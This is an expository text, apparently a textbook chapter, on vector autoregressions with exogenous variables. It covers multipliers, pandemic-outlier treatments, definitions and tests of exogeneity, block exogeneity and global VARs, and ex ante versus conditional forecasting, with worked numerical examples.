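The sum of all the multipliers is the long-run multiplier. It is finite if the effects die out, as they do in a stationary system, and with one lag it equals (I − A)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix. The same answer comes from holding x constant and finding the values at which growth and inflation stop changing. Setting gₜ = gₜ₋₁ and πₜ = πₜ₋₁ in the example gives

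0.5g + 0.2π = 1.0 − 0.02x

−0.1g + 0.3π = 0.5 + 0.05x

and the solution is g = 1.18 − 0.094x and π = 2.06 + 0.135x.

If the oil price rises 1 percentage point faster every year, growth is eventually 0.094 percentage points lower and inflation 0.135 points higher. The same numbers give the total effect of a one-off rise. After a 10 per cent increase, the yearly growth shortfalls add up to 0.94 points, so output ends up about 0.9 per cent lower than it would have been. Only about a fifth of that loss comes in the first year.

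A multiplier can also start near zero and then grow. SAS's *Impulse Response Function* lists the response of General Electric's share value to an extra dollar of Westinghouse investment as −0.02 in the same year, 1.57 a year later and 1.80 the year after. The small first response is expected because the data give the share value with a year's delay. Almost all of the jump to 1.57 comes through General Electric's own investment, which rises by 1.69 and has a coefficient of 0.95 in the next year's share-value equation. After five years the responses add up to 8.47, and the total is still growing by about 1.6 a year.

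Long-run multipliers are much less certain than impact multipliers because small errors in the lag coefficients accumulate. If the coefficient on past inflation in the oil example were 0.8 instead of 0.7, the effect on inflation in the first year would still be 0.05, but the long-run effect would rise from 0.135 to 0.192.

### The VARX as part of a larger VAR

A VARX is what remains of a larger VAR after the forecaster removes the equations for x. Suppose that the oil price follows

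xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ + wₜ

where w is the unpredictable part of the change. Substituting this into the example gives a VAR(1) with three variables:

gₜ = 1.0 + 0.5gₜ₋₁ − 0.2πₜ₋₁ − 0.006xₜ₋₁ + (e₁ₜ − 0.02wₜ)

πₜ = 0.5 + 0.1gₜ₋₁ + 0.7πₜ₋₁ + 0.015xₜ₋₁ + (e₂ₜ + 0.05wₜ)

xₜ = 0gₜ₋₁ + 0πₜ₋₁ + 0.3xₜ₋₁ + wₜ

An unrestricted VAR would estimate all nine lag coefficients. Here two of them are zero, because past growth and inflation in a small country do not affect the world oil price. In general, a VARX requires zeros on every lag of y in every equation for x. (Whether these zeros are enough to make x exogenous depends on what the model is for.)

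The three equations also show the trade-off between using current and lagged x. In the first two, the surprise in this year's oil price is part of the error. In the original form, the equations have smaller errors because xₜ on the right-hand side accounts for that surprise, but the forecaster has to supply a value for xₜ.

Leaving out the equations for x reduces the number of coefficients to estimate. Sims's six-variable system with four lags has 150, counting the constants but not the time trends. Treating import prices as exogenous, with four lags, leaves 5 × (1 + 20 + 4) = 125. The 25 coefficients removed are those of the import-price equation, which was the one that kept changing in Sims's data. The other five equations become shorter only if the forecaster also uses fewer lags of import prices. With one lag, the total falls to 110.

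Nicholson and colleagues recommend the VARX for forecasters who want to predict only some of the series. It is also popular for small open economies, where many important influences come from abroad. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 1997 model that David Cushman and Tao Zha used to study Canadian monetary policy.

The model no longer forecasts x, and the usual margins of error leave out the uncertainty about x. In the example, if the oil price rises by 20 points more than the forecaster assumed, inflation will be one point higher than forecast that year, even if the inflation equation is exactly right.

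The model also leaves out any feedback from y to x. Suppose the country is large, and an extra point of growth raises the oil price by 3 per cent a year later. After a surprise extra point of growth, the VARX forecasts that next year's inflation will be 0.1 points higher. The true effect is 0.1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.25 points, because the extra growth also raises the oil price.

### Constants, trends and dummies

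Some exogenous variables follow the calendar, so their future values are known exactly. Klein's 1950 model had one, the calendar year. The constant in each equation is the coefficient on another, a variable that always equals 1. In the oil example, this variable's long-run multipliers are 1.18 for growth and 2.06 for inflation, the averages to which the two series return when the oil price is steady.

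Econometricians call variables such as a constant or a time trend deterministic terms. Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak (2026), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars*, describe software for the International Labour Organization's forecasts of employment, unemployment and participation in 189 countries. Each country has a VAR in four variables, and the deterministic terms go into a separate vector with its own coefficient matrix, as the exogenous variables do in a VARX. With one lag, a constant and a trend, each equation has six coefficients, four on the lagged variables and two on the deterministic terms.

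A time trend is a variable that equals 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sims included one in every equation, which brought each to 26 coefficients. Trends can distort long forecasts because the model extends them indefinitely, even if the growth they represent has slowed.

Seasonal terms are dummy variables, which equal 1 in some periods and 0 in the rest. A quarterly model with a constant needs three of them, such as one each for the second, third and fourth quarters. If it had a fourth, the dummies would add up to 1 in every period, duplicating the constant, and least squares could not estimate their coefficients and the constant separately.

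A step dummy equals 0 up to some date and 1 afterwards, so it can represent a lasting change such as a new inflation target. If the target lowers the constant in the inflation equation of the oil example by 0.3, inflation falls by 0.3 points in the first year and by 0.88 points in the long run, while growth ends up 0.35 points higher. A forecaster who sets the dummy to 1 in future years assumes that the new policy will last.

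### The pandemic months

A dummy can also stand for a single month, which is one way to handle the extreme figures from 2020. The American unemployment rate rose by 0.7 percentage points in March 2020, about seven times its typical monthly change, and by another 10 points in April, to 14.7 per cent. Least squares minimizes squared errors, so a few months like these can affect the estimates more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

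Adding one dummy for each extreme month has the same effect on the other coefficients as dropping those months. The dummy for April 2020 is zero in every other month, so its coefficient affects only April's error. Whatever the other coefficients are, this one can be set to make April's error exactly zero. The other coefficients are therefore chosen to fit the remaining months. April's figures still appear as lags in the equations for later months, until April 2021 in a model with 12 lags.

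In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song used a model that combines monthly and quarterly series, and recommended leaving out the extreme months of March to June 2020. According to Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors* (2023), the model's forecasts from July 2020 onward were about as good as those from before the pandemic.

Dropping the months also removes them from the estimate of how large the errors usually are. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, kept the months but allowed their errors to be larger:

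yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜeₜ

The scale factor sₜ is 1 before March 2020, takes separate values for March, April and May, and then falls back toward 1 at a steady rate. If the factors are known, the forecaster divides both sides of the equation by sₜ and estimates the model in the usual way. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the factors along with the rest of the model. The method is simpler than most models of changing volatility because the start date of the change is known.

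Lenza and Primiceri applied this method to monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. The estimated scaling factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. Dividing the April observation by 70 gives its squared error about 1/4,900 of the weight of an ordinary month's, so dropping the three months gave nearly the same impulse responses. When they treated the three months as ordinary data, the impulse responses became explosive.

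The forecasts differed more. Lenza and Primiceri forecast the other variables assuming that unemployment would follow the June 2020 consensus of professional forecasters, falling to 9 per cent by the end of 2020 and 7 per cent by the end of 2021. Dropping the pandemic months produced much narrower forecast ranges, especially for consumption over the next few months. They concluded that this vastly underestimates uncertainty, though in the abstract of the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they write only that it may do so.

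Their data ended in May 2020, too early to estimate how fast the volatility would fade, so the width of their own ranges depended on an assumed rate of about 20 per cent a month. At that rate, the volatility factor falls from 20 in May to 16 in June and 2.3 the following May. The ranges were probably more realistic than those of a model without the pandemic, but there was not yet enough data to estimate how much wider they should be.

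Cascaldi-Garcia's pandemic priors are a compromise between dropping the months from March to August 2020 and treating them as ordinary data. The method adds a dummy for each of these months to a Bayesian VAR (BVAR), in which a prior distribution pulls the coefficients toward values chosen in advance. The prior pulls the dummies' coefficients toward zero, with a strength set by the parameter φ. When φ is close to zero, the dummies can absorb the pandemic's effects, which amounts to dropping the months. When φ is very large, the dummies have no effect and the months count as ordinary data.

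A little algebra shows what happens in between. Let r be the error for one month before the dummy, and δ the dummy's coefficient. The method in effect chooses δ to minimize

(r − δ)² + φ²δ²

The solution is δ = r/(1 + φ²), which leaves φ²/(1 + φ²) of the original squared error. Cascaldi-Garcia tried values of φ from 0.001 to 5 and kept the one that made the observed data most probable. In a model with eight American series, this was 0.05, which leaves 1/401 of the squared error. Dividing the month's data by a scale factor of about 20 would give the same weight, which is very close to what Lenza and Primiceri estimated for March and May.

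| Treatment | Weight of April 2020's squared error (ordinary month = 1) | Assumed size of errors after the dummies end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 1 | Inflated by the pandemic errors |
| One dummy per month | 0 | Normal |
| Lenza and Primiceri's scaling | about 1/4,900 | Above normal at first, then fading |
| Pandemic priors, φ = 0.05 | 1/401 | Close to normal |

Cascaldi-Garcia objects that Lenza and Primiceri scale every variable by the same factor, even though some variables behaved fairly normally. The S&P 500 share index fell by 19 per cent in March 2020, about as much as in October 2008. But Cascaldi-Garcia's pandemic priors also use the same φ for every variable, so they give March 2020 a weight of 1/401 in the share-price equation too. The estimated dummies differ between variables, which helps to describe the pandemic but does not change those weights.

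Treating the pandemic months as ordinary data, rather than giving them little weight, visibly changed forecasts even years later. Cascaldi-Garcia estimated the eight-variable model on data from 1975 to 2022, of which the six pandemic months are about 1 per cent. With those months treated as ordinary, the model forecast that unemployment would rise to about 4.5 per cent by the end of 2023. With pandemic priors the forecast was about 4 per cent, and the rate first published for December 2023 was 3.7 per cent. One forecast is weak evidence, but the February 2024 revision of *Pandemic Priors* also reports more accurate forecasts than alternative methods in out-of-sample tests. The choice among dropping March to June, scaling the errors and using pandemic priors mattered less for the model's estimated dynamics, since all three gave very similar impulse responses.

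All these methods require the forecaster to name the unusual months. Kim (2025), in *Macroeconomic forecasting with outlier-robust VAR*, identifies them from the data instead. The method squares errors as usual up to a threshold, beyond which the penalty grows only in proportion to the error, so any one month has limited influence but is not removed. The method flagged about 1 per cent of the observations for each variable, including September 2008 for industrial production as well as the first months of the pandemic.

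Kim compared forecasts from March 2020 to June 2023 for five monthly American series, using revised data. The benchmark was a standard VAR with no special treatment of the pandemic. Estimated on data through April 2020, that VAR had forecast negative unemployment for 2022. Even so, the robust version's RMSFE was within 4 per cent of the standard VAR's in 17 of 20 combinations of series and horizon. The largest improvement was for payroll employment four months ahead, with a ratio of 0.75. Gains were larger in average absolute error, which gives less weight to a few huge misses. Those ratios were 0.60 for the same payroll forecasts and 0.83 for unemployment a year ahead.

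A more elaborate model, whose error variance drifts and occasionally jumps, did worse than the standard VAR in most cases. Its RMSFE for unemployment was 39 per cent lower one month ahead but more than five times as high a year ahead. Kim did not test monthly dummies or Lenza and Primiceri's scaling.

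## When a variable counts as exogenous

The output of a VARX regression does not show whether the series in x are exogenous, so treating them as exogenous must be justified on other grounds. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, found that economists used "exogenous" in at least three ways. Theorists use it for a variable that their theory does not try to explain. Applied econometricians mean a regressor that lets least squares find the coefficients they care about. Time-series econometricians mean that the errors are unrelated to the regressor, often at every date.

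### Predetermined and strictly exogenous variables

A small example with invented numbers separates these meanings. Let y be inflation in a small country and x the percentage fall in its currency against the dollar, with both as deviations from their averages:

yₜ = 0.2xₜ + uₜ

xₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + wₜ

A 1 per cent fall in the currency raises inflation by 0.2 points in the same quarter. The coefficient δ measures the effect of inflation on the currency in the next quarter. The errors u and w may be related within a quarter but not across quarters.

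The variable x is predetermined if xₜ is unrelated to this quarter's error uₜ and to all later errors. It is strictly exogenous if xₜ is also unrelated to all earlier errors. Suppose that u and w are unrelated and δ is 0.3. An unexpected one-point rise in inflation this quarter then weakens the currency by 0.3 per cent next quarter, so xₜ₊₁ is related to uₜ. The currency is therefore predetermined but not strictly exogenous. It would be strictly exogenous if δ were zero.

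The lagged variables in a VAR are predetermined as long as the errors are uncorrelated over time, which is enough for least squares to give consistent estimates. They cannot be strictly exogenous, because last quarter's inflation contains last quarter's error.

### Weak, strong and super exogeneity

Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979), in *Exogeneity*, called a variable exogenous for a particular purpose of analysis if a statistician can take its values as given without losing information relevant to that purpose. The paper appeared in *Econometrica* in 1983, and its three kinds of exogeneity are now standard.

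All three begin by splitting the model in two. The conditional model describes y given the current x and the past, with parameters φ₁. The marginal model describes x given the past, with parameters φ₂. In the example, the marginal model is the currency equation. Weak exogeneity requires that the parameters of interest depend only on φ₁, and that knowing either φ₁ or φ₂ does not narrow down the other.

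| Kind | Requirement | Task it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Parameters of interest come from the conditional model alone, and φ₁ and φ₂ are free of each other | Estimating those parameters without an equation for x |
| Strong | Weak exogeneity, and y does not Granger-cause x | Forecasting y several periods ahead from a separate forecast of x |
| Super | Weak exogeneity, and φ₁ stays the same when φ₂ changes | Predicting the effect of a new policy for x |

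The absence of Granger causality from y to x is neither necessary nor sufficient for x to be weakly exogenous, so a test for Granger causality cannot by itself establish whether x is weakly exogenous.

The regression can be correct even if inflation Granger-causes the currency. This happens in the case above, with δ = 0.3 and unrelated errors, where regressing inflation on the currency still gives the correct coefficient of 0.2.

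To see that it is not sufficient, set δ to zero and let the errors be related. News of a large budget deficit, for example, might lead investors to sell the currency and firms to raise prices. Say that u is on average 0.1 points higher for each surprise 1 per cent fall in the currency. Since wₜ = xₜ − 0.5xₜ₋₁, the regression gives

yₜ = 0.2xₜ + 0.1(xₜ − 0.5xₜ₋₁) = 0.3xₜ − 0.05xₜ₋₁

plus an error that is unrelated to x. Inflation does not Granger-cause the currency, but the coefficient is 0.3 instead of 0.2. The only way back to 0.2 is to divide 0.05 by the 0.5 in the currency equation and subtract the result from 0.3. That takes a parameter from the marginal model, so x is not weakly exogenous for the 0.2.

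A forecaster may not need to isolate the currency's own effect on inflation. If the currency unexpectedly falls by 1 per cent, the forecaster should raise the inflation forecast by 0.3 points, because such falls tend to come with other inflationary news. The currency is weakly exogenous for this 0.3 coefficient. A central bank that wants to know what would happen if it pushed the currency down itself needs the currency's own effect, which is 0.2 points.

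Leamer also shows that exogeneity depends on the purpose of the analysis, using the equation y = bx + Z, where Z is unobserved. Defining W as Z − x turns the equation into y = (b + 1)x + W. If Z is unrelated to x, then W is related to x, so whether x is exogenous depends on whether the coefficient of interest is b or b + 1.

Forecasting further ahead requires strong exogeneity, because a separate forecast of x leaves out any feedback from y. For example, if δ = 0.3 and the errors are unrelated, inflation 4 points above its average should weaken the currency by an extra 1.2 per cent next quarter, which adds 0.24 points to inflation.

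Policy analysis requires coefficients that stay the same when the behaviour of x changes. Suppose the errors are related and a new exchange-rate policy makes currency movements last longer, raising the coefficient on lagged x from 0.5 to 0.9. The regression becomes yₜ = 0.3xₜ − 0.09xₜ₋₁, so a forecaster using the old coefficients has the wrong equation. If the errors were unrelated, the coefficient of 0.2 would stay the same, provided that firms did not change how they set prices. The Lucas critique is that firms might change this in response to the new policy.

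### How to test each kind

A common test of weak exogeneity regresses x on its past and adds the residuals, which estimate w, to the regression of y on x. If x is weakly exogenous, adding them should make no difference. In the case with related errors, the residuals have a coefficient of about 0.1.

The test works in this example only because xₜ₋₁ does not appear in the inflation equation. If last quarter's currency also affected inflation directly, the regression would have to include xₜ, xₜ₋₁ and the residual. Any two of these determine the third, so least squares could not separate their effects. The researcher therefore has to assume one exclusion to test another, and Sims objected that few exclusions in macroeconomics are credible.

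Strong exogeneity adds a Granger test of whether past y helps to predict x. An alternative is to regress y on past, current and future x. Next quarter's currency movements presumably don't cause this quarter's inflation, so a significant coefficient on future x suggests feedback from y to x. In linear models, the two tests check the same condition. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, extended both ideas to data for which linear prediction is inadequate, such as yes-or-no outcomes. For such data, the test with future x is weaker unless the researcher also controls for past y.

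With three or more variables, the ordinary Granger test can miss feedback that takes more than one period. Suppose American growth does not help predict next quarter's oil price once Chinese growth is known. It may still help predict Chinese growth next quarter, and therefore the oil price two quarters from now. Renault and Dufour (1998), in *Short Run and Long Run Causality in Time Series*, worked out when the absence of causality one period ahead extends to longer horizons. A forecaster who treats both the oil price and Chinese growth as exogenous should therefore test whether American growth helps predict either of them.

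Super exogeneity is harder to test because the behaviour of x has to change first. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, look for such changes by modelling x and adding a dummy for every observation, in batches because the data can't support them all at once. They then add the significant dummies to the equation for y given x. If the dummies are significant there too, the relation between y and x shifted when x did, and the test rejects super exogeneity.

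Their simulations show that such tests can miss large changes. They generated 100 observations from a two-variable VAR and changed every lag coefficient and both constants after observation 75, choosing the new values so that the long-run averages stayed the same. A Chow test, which compares a model's fit before and after a date, rejected stability less than 13 per cent of the time at the 1 per cent level. When they instead changed only the constants, by five times the standard deviation of the errors, the test rejected almost every time, because this much smaller change moved the averages. Passing one of these tests therefore gives little reassurance if the average of x has not shifted during the sample.

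Granger tests have a similar problem in short samples. If the true feedback coefficient is as large as its standard error, a test at the 5 per cent level detects it only about 17 per cent of the time. The coefficient must be about 2.8 times its standard error for the test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. A confidence interval is more useful than the test result alone. An estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.15 is not significantly different from zero, but is also compatible with a feedback of 0.3, which was large enough to spoil the forecasts above.

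Leamer doubts that any definition of exogeneity is both useful and testable. He calls x exogenous to y if the distribution of y given x would stay the same under a specified set of changes to the process that generates x. Past data cannot show whether this holds for a change that nobody has tried. He also suggests renaming Granger causality "precedence", since the test only shows whether movements in one variable regularly come before movements in another.

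### Weather, oil and interest rates

Weather is about as exogenous as economic data get, since nothing that farmers or shoppers do this year changes this year's weather. Even so, it can fail a Granger test. Traders read weather forecasts, so the price of oranges may rise the day before a frost and help predict the temperature, though it did not cause the frost. The effect of a dry year on the harvest would also change if droughts became common, because farmers would plant different crops.

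For the United States, the world oil price is not strongly exogenous. Americans use about a fifth of the world's oil, so an American boom raises the price, possibly within the same quarter. If the price rises that quickly, it is not weakly exogenous for the effect of the oil price on American output either, because the regression mixes that effect with the effect of output on the price.

A small oil importer does not have this feedback, but it can still have related errors. A worldwide boom raises both the oil price and demand for the country's exports. A regression of its output on the oil price may then show little harm from expensive oil, because many of the price rises in the data came with strong export demand. This coefficient may be fine for routine forecasts, but it will mislead if the next price rise comes from a war that cuts supply. Adding world output to x should help the regression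 separate the two influences.

The Federal Reserve sets its interest rate with the American economy in mind, so Canada's economy should have little effect on it. But the Fed tends to raise the rate during American booms, when Canadian exports are also doing well. A Canadian model that includes the American interest rate but not American output would probably understate how much higher rates hurt the Canadian economy.

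A central bank's own policy rate is the clearest case of a variable that is not exogenous, and here a Granger test can fail completely. Let π be the gap between inflation and its target, and r the gap between the policy rate and its normal level:

πₜ = 0.8πₜ₋₁ − 0.5rₜ₋₁ + uₜ

If the bank sets rₜ = 1.6πₜ, the first two terms cancel and inflation is πₜ = uₜ. Neither variable's past values then help to predict the other. The bank sets the rate entirely in response to inflation, and each extra point on the rate lowers the next quarter's inflation by half a point, but Granger tests could lead someone to conclude that the rate is exogenous and has no effect. Buiter, in *Granger Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness*, reports the same kind of result for a variety of policy rules in a model with rational expectations. In every example, the policy instrument was effective but did not Granger-cause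 its target.

Economists can sometimes analyse policy without super exogeneity. White and Pettenuzzo (2010), in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, divide a VAR into policy instruments and target variables, and assume that the targets do not respond to the instruments within the same period. The target equations then contain only past values, so a new policy rule changes the instrument equations but not the target equations. They find this plausible because a central bank can study how the public behaves, while members of the public have different aims and limited information about the bank. But the result assumes that the public's own coefficients stay fixed when the rule changes, which Lucas disputed.

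### Foreign variables in models of small economies

Models of small open economies often treat a whole group of foreign variables as exogenous. In *Identifying monetary policy in a small open economy under flexible exchange rates*, Cushman and Zha (1997) argued that earlier studies had found puzzling effects of monetary policy because their method of identifying policy did not suit such economies. Estima's replication page, *Cushman Zha JME 1997*, lists the model's 11 variables in two blocks. The Canadian block contains a short-term interest rate, the exchange rate, exports to and imports from the United States, consumer prices, the money supply and industrial production. The outside block contains the federal funds rate, US consumer prices, US industrial production and world commodity prices.

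The outside variables affect the Canadian ones, but no Canadian variable, current or lagged, appears in the equation for any outside variable. Economists call this restriction block exogeneity. For each lag, an unrestricted system would have 11 × 11 = 121 coefficients, and the restriction sets 4 × 7 = 28 of them to zero.

A VARX with the four outside variables in x would imply the same zeros but omit the equations for those variables. Cushman and Zha's model keeps those equations, so it can forecast American interest rates, use those forecasts in its Canadian equations, and trace the effects of an American shock. Bhuiyan later used block exogeneity in a Bayesian model of Canada and found that Canadian variables respond significantly to surprise changes in the federal funds rate and that external shocks account for an important part of the fluctuations in Canadian output.

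Block exogeneity makes the uncertainty harder to calculate. The Canadian equations have more regressors than the outside ones, so the shortcut of estimating one equation at a time no longer works for the whole system. According to Estima, the original study's simulations for measuring uncertainty contain technical errors. Estima's replication gives different results, mainly in the width of the confidence bands.

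The global VAR, which Pesaran, Schuermann and Weiner introduced in 2004, extends this idea to many countries. It covers 25 countries in 11 countries or regions, each with its own small model. With one lag, the model for region i is

yᵢₜ = cᵢ + Aᵢyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + Bᵢ₀y*ᵢₜ + Bᵢ₁y*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + eᵢₜ

where y* contains averages of foreign output, inflation and so on, weighted by how much region i trades with each of the others. With five variables per region, a single VAR for all 11 regions would have 55 lag coefficients in each equation. Here each equation has 15 coefficients besides the constant, five each on the region's own lags, the current foreign averages and their lags.

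The foreign averages are exogenous only while each regional model is estimated. The modellers then solve all the models together. Since each region's foreign average consists of other regions' endogenous variables, every variable becomes endogenous, and a shock in Japan can affect Korea and then Japan again.

Estimating the regional models separately requires the foreign averages to be weakly exogenous. The argument for this is that most economies are small compared with the rest of the world, and that shocks peculiar to single countries largely cancel out in an average. Many of the series drift over time but keep a stable long-run relation to one another, which econometricians call cointegration. If a region's departures from its long-run relations do not help predict the foreign averages, those averages are weakly exogenous for the long-run coefficients. Pesaran and his co-authors tested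 this condition and did not reject it in most cases, although with about 80 quarters of data they could easily have missed moderate feedback.

Foreign variables are harder to treat as exogenous for the United States, because it makes up a large part of every other country's foreign average. Later global VARs usually leave foreign interest rates and share prices out of the US model, and treat the oil price as endogenous in that model and exogenous in all the others.

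### An applied example from Indonesia

Some applied VARX studies argue for their choice of exogenous variables less carefully. In *Forecasting Indonesia's Export Revenue through a Vector Autoregressive Exogenous Approach*, Sudarwanto, Puteri and colleagues (2026) use monthly data to forecast oil and gas exports and other exports, with the rupiah-dollar exchange rate and the American oil price as exogenous variables. They define an exogenous variable as one that influences the others without being influenced by them, and they did test this. With five lags of each export series and six of each exogenous variable, each export equation has 23 coefficients, estimated from about 100 months of data.

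| Does the first help to predict the second? | F-statistic, oil and gas exports | F-statistic, other exports |
|---|---|---|
| Exports → exchange rate | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Exports → oil price | 0.54 | 1.86 |
| Exchange rate → exports | 1.85 | 1.34 |
| Oil price → exports | 4.41 | 5.08 |

None of the four tests for feedback from exports gives an F-statistic above 2.32, the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level. Sudarwanto and colleagues take this as support for treating both variables as exogenous.

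The conclusion is plausible for the oil price on other grounds, since Indonesia is a small part of the world oil market, but it is doubtful for the rupiah. Exporters exchange dollars for rupiah, so a bad month for exports can weaken the currency within the same month, and a test that uses only past exports will not detect this. The exchange rate also does not significantly help to predict either kind of exports on its own, so the tests provide little evidence about influence in either direction. An earlier Indonesian model that the study cites used the Jakarta share index to forecast exports. Treating that index as exogenous is no easier to defend, because share prices react to news about exporters' profits.

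The forecasts were reasonably accurate, with an average absolute error for total exports of 6.9 per cent in 2024 and 5.6 per cent from January to July 2025. But the study gives no forecast errors for a VAR without the two exogenous variables, so it is not clear how much those variables helped. Good forecasts would not show that the rupiah is exogenous, since a variable can be a useful predictor even if other variables in the model affect it.

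### Keeping every variable endogenous

A forecaster who doubts that a variable is exogenous can put it in y, as Sims did with import prices. An unrestricted VAR can then pick up any feedback from the other variables to this one, and if there is none, it will estimate feedback coefficients close to zero, given enough data. The model also produces its own forecasts of the variable.

The condition "given enough data" is a problem because each coefficient that least squares estimates raises the mean squared error of a one-period forecast by roughly 1/T of the error variance, where T is the number of observations. For example, a model might use 20 years of monthly data and 12 lags of Cushman and Zha's 11 variables. With block exogeneity, an equation for an American variable has 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 coefficients. Without it, the equation has another 84, for the lags of the Canadian variables.

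| American equation | Coefficients | Mean squared error if Canada has no effect (error variance = 1) | Mean squared error if omitting Canada adds 5% to the error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With block exogeneity | 49 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| Unrestricted | 133 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

In the last column the restriction is false, yet the restricted model's RMSFE is still about 10 per cent lower. Omitting the Canadian variables would have to raise the error variance by about 29 per cent before the unrestricted equation forecast better. (The rule understates the cost of estimating this many coefficients, so the true advantage of the restriction would be larger.)

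This calculation supports restrictions that are nearly true, such as the assumption that Canada has no influence on the United States. It does not justify treating the rupiah or a central bank's own interest rate as exogenous, because feedback from the other variables in the model may be large. It also applies only to forecasts, not to estimates of a policy's effects.

Nicholson and colleagues treat American series as exogenous when forecasting Canadian ones. When a variable is less clearly exogenous, a Bayesian prior on the feedback coefficients is a softer restriction than treating it as exogenous, since strong evidence of feedback in the data still affects the forecast.

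## Forecasting when the future exogenous values are unknown

A VARX does not forecast its exogenous variables, so a forecaster who uses oil prices as an exogenous variable to predict inflation over the next two years has to get future oil prices from another source.

### Where the future values come from

Time trends and seasonal dummies have known future values, and a tax rate that a parliament has already passed for next year is nearly as certain.

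For most other variables the forecaster can borrow a forecast, for example from a survey or a futures market. If oil costs $60 a barrel today and a contract for delivery in a year costs $66, the forecaster can set x to 10 per cent. (The $66 may differ from what traders really expect, because some of them are paying to avoid risk.)

Borrowed paths can go out of date quickly. In one of several oil-price scenarios that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published in 2025, renewed conflict in the Middle East pushed the price to $81 by the end of that year, before it eased to $70 by the end of 2026. *The Impact of the 2026 Iran War on U.S. Inflation* (Kilian, Plante and colleagues, 2026) gives the actual price in late January 2026 as about $60. War then closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the Persian Gulf's oil, and the price averaged $91 in March. The scenario was not a forecast,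 but a VARX that used it would have had an oil price that was far too high in January and too low in March.

The forecaster can also build a separate model of x. The simplest such model is the equation xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ + wₜ from the oil example. After a 10 per cent rise this year, it forecasts rises of 3 per cent next year and 0.9 per cent the year after. This approach requires x to be strongly exogenous.

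Kilian and colleagues took their oil prices from a much more elaborate model, a DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model of the world economy, which is built from optimising households and firms with random shocks. They assumed that the strait would stay closed for one, two or three quarters, and the model gave oil prices as high as $110, $132 and $167. They converted each path into petrol prices and fed these into a monthly VAR of American inflation as a series of price shocks. In the VAR, the closures raised consumer-price inflation over the four quarters of 2026 by 0.35, 0.79 and 1.47 percentage points. With two models, they could describe the oil market in detail without having to describe American monetary policy and price-setting in the same system.

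Another option is to move the oil price into y, which means estimating more coefficients. The joint VAR then forecasts the oil price along with the other variables in y, and its forecast error includes oil price surprises.

All these methods can produce iterated forecasts, made one period at a time, with each forecast feeding into the next. A direct forecast instead uses a separate regression for each horizon, with the future value of y on the left and only current and past data on the right. If oil follows the equation above, the regression for inflation two years ahead is

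πₜ₊₂ = 0.95 + 0.12gₜ + 0.47πₜ + 0.0144xₜ + error

With growth and inflation at 2 per cent and oil up 10 per cent this year, the forecast is 2.27 per cent. Iterating the one-year equations gives the same number. The two forecasts usually differ in practice, because the forecaster estimates each regression's coefficients from limited data.

The direct regression does not need future oil prices, and the size of its past errors already reflects oil surprises. But it does not take next year's oil price as an input, so forecasters cannot use it to estimate what would happen to inflation if oil prices rose by 30 per cent.

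### Ex ante and ex post forecasts

An ex ante forecast uses only what the forecaster knew at the time, so it needs a forecast of x. An ex post forecast uses the values of x that later occurred.

The difference in accuracy can be large. Suppose that the error in the oil example's inflation equation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that the forecaster's error about next year's oil price has a standard deviation of 15 points and is independent of it. Each point of error about oil moves inflation by 0.05 points, so the standard deviation of the ex ante forecast error is

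√(0.5² + (0.05 × 15)²) = √(0.25 + 0.5625) ≈ 0.90

A forecaster who ignored the uncertainty about oil would publish a 95 per cent range of about ±1 point, but inflation would fall inside it only about 72 per cent of the time.

Oil forecast errors in both years affect the two-year-ahead growth forecast, with multipliers of 0.05 and 0.033. If those errors are independent of each other, and the error in the growth equation has a standard deviation of 1 point and is unrelated to the other errors, the growth forecast error has a standard deviation of 1.09 points. It would be 0.62 points if oil were known in advance.

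An ex post test makes the VARX look much better than it would have been in use. An ordinary VAR in growth and inflation leaves out oil and so misses its whole effect. If nobody can predict changes in the oil price, this VAR's RMSFE one year ahead is also 0.90. In an ex post test, the VARX has an RMSFE of 0.50 and a ratio of 0.55 to the VAR, a very large improvement by the standards of this field. In an ex ante test, the ratio is 1 because the forecaster has no useful forecast of x. If oil follows the separate equation with its coefficient of 0.3, the ex ante improvement is at most about 3 per cent.

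Ex post forecasts help show where the errors come from. If a model does well ex post and badly ex ante, the equations are probably fine and the forecasts of x are the problem. Green and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the Commerce Department's model.

A model can also forecast worse ex post than ex ante, which suggests that its estimate of the effect of x is wrong. If the true effect of oil on inflation were 0.01 and the model used 0.05, the error would be 0.78 using the actual oil price and 0.52 assuming no change in the price.

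### Conditional forecasts inside a VAR

Forecasters often want to fix the future path of a variable that the model itself explains. A central bank might ask what inflation will be if its interest rate stays at 5 per cent. *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions* (Doan, Litterman and Sims, 1983) showed how to calculate the most likely path of every variable under such a condition. *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (Waggoner and Zha, 1998, published in a journal in 1999) showed how to calculate the range of uncertainty around these paths.

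The method works through the future shocks. In a VAR, each future value equals the ordinary forecast plus a weighted sum of the shocks between now and then, and the weights are the impulse responses. Fixing a future value therefore restricts the shocks. Collect them in a list ε, scaled so that each has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the others. The conditions are then

R′ε = r

where r is the gap between each assumed value and the ordinary forecast, and R contains the impulse responses of the restricted values. Many combinations of shocks satisfy this. If the shocks are normally distributed, those that satisfy it have

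mean R(R′R)⁻¹r and variance I − R(R′R)⁻¹R′

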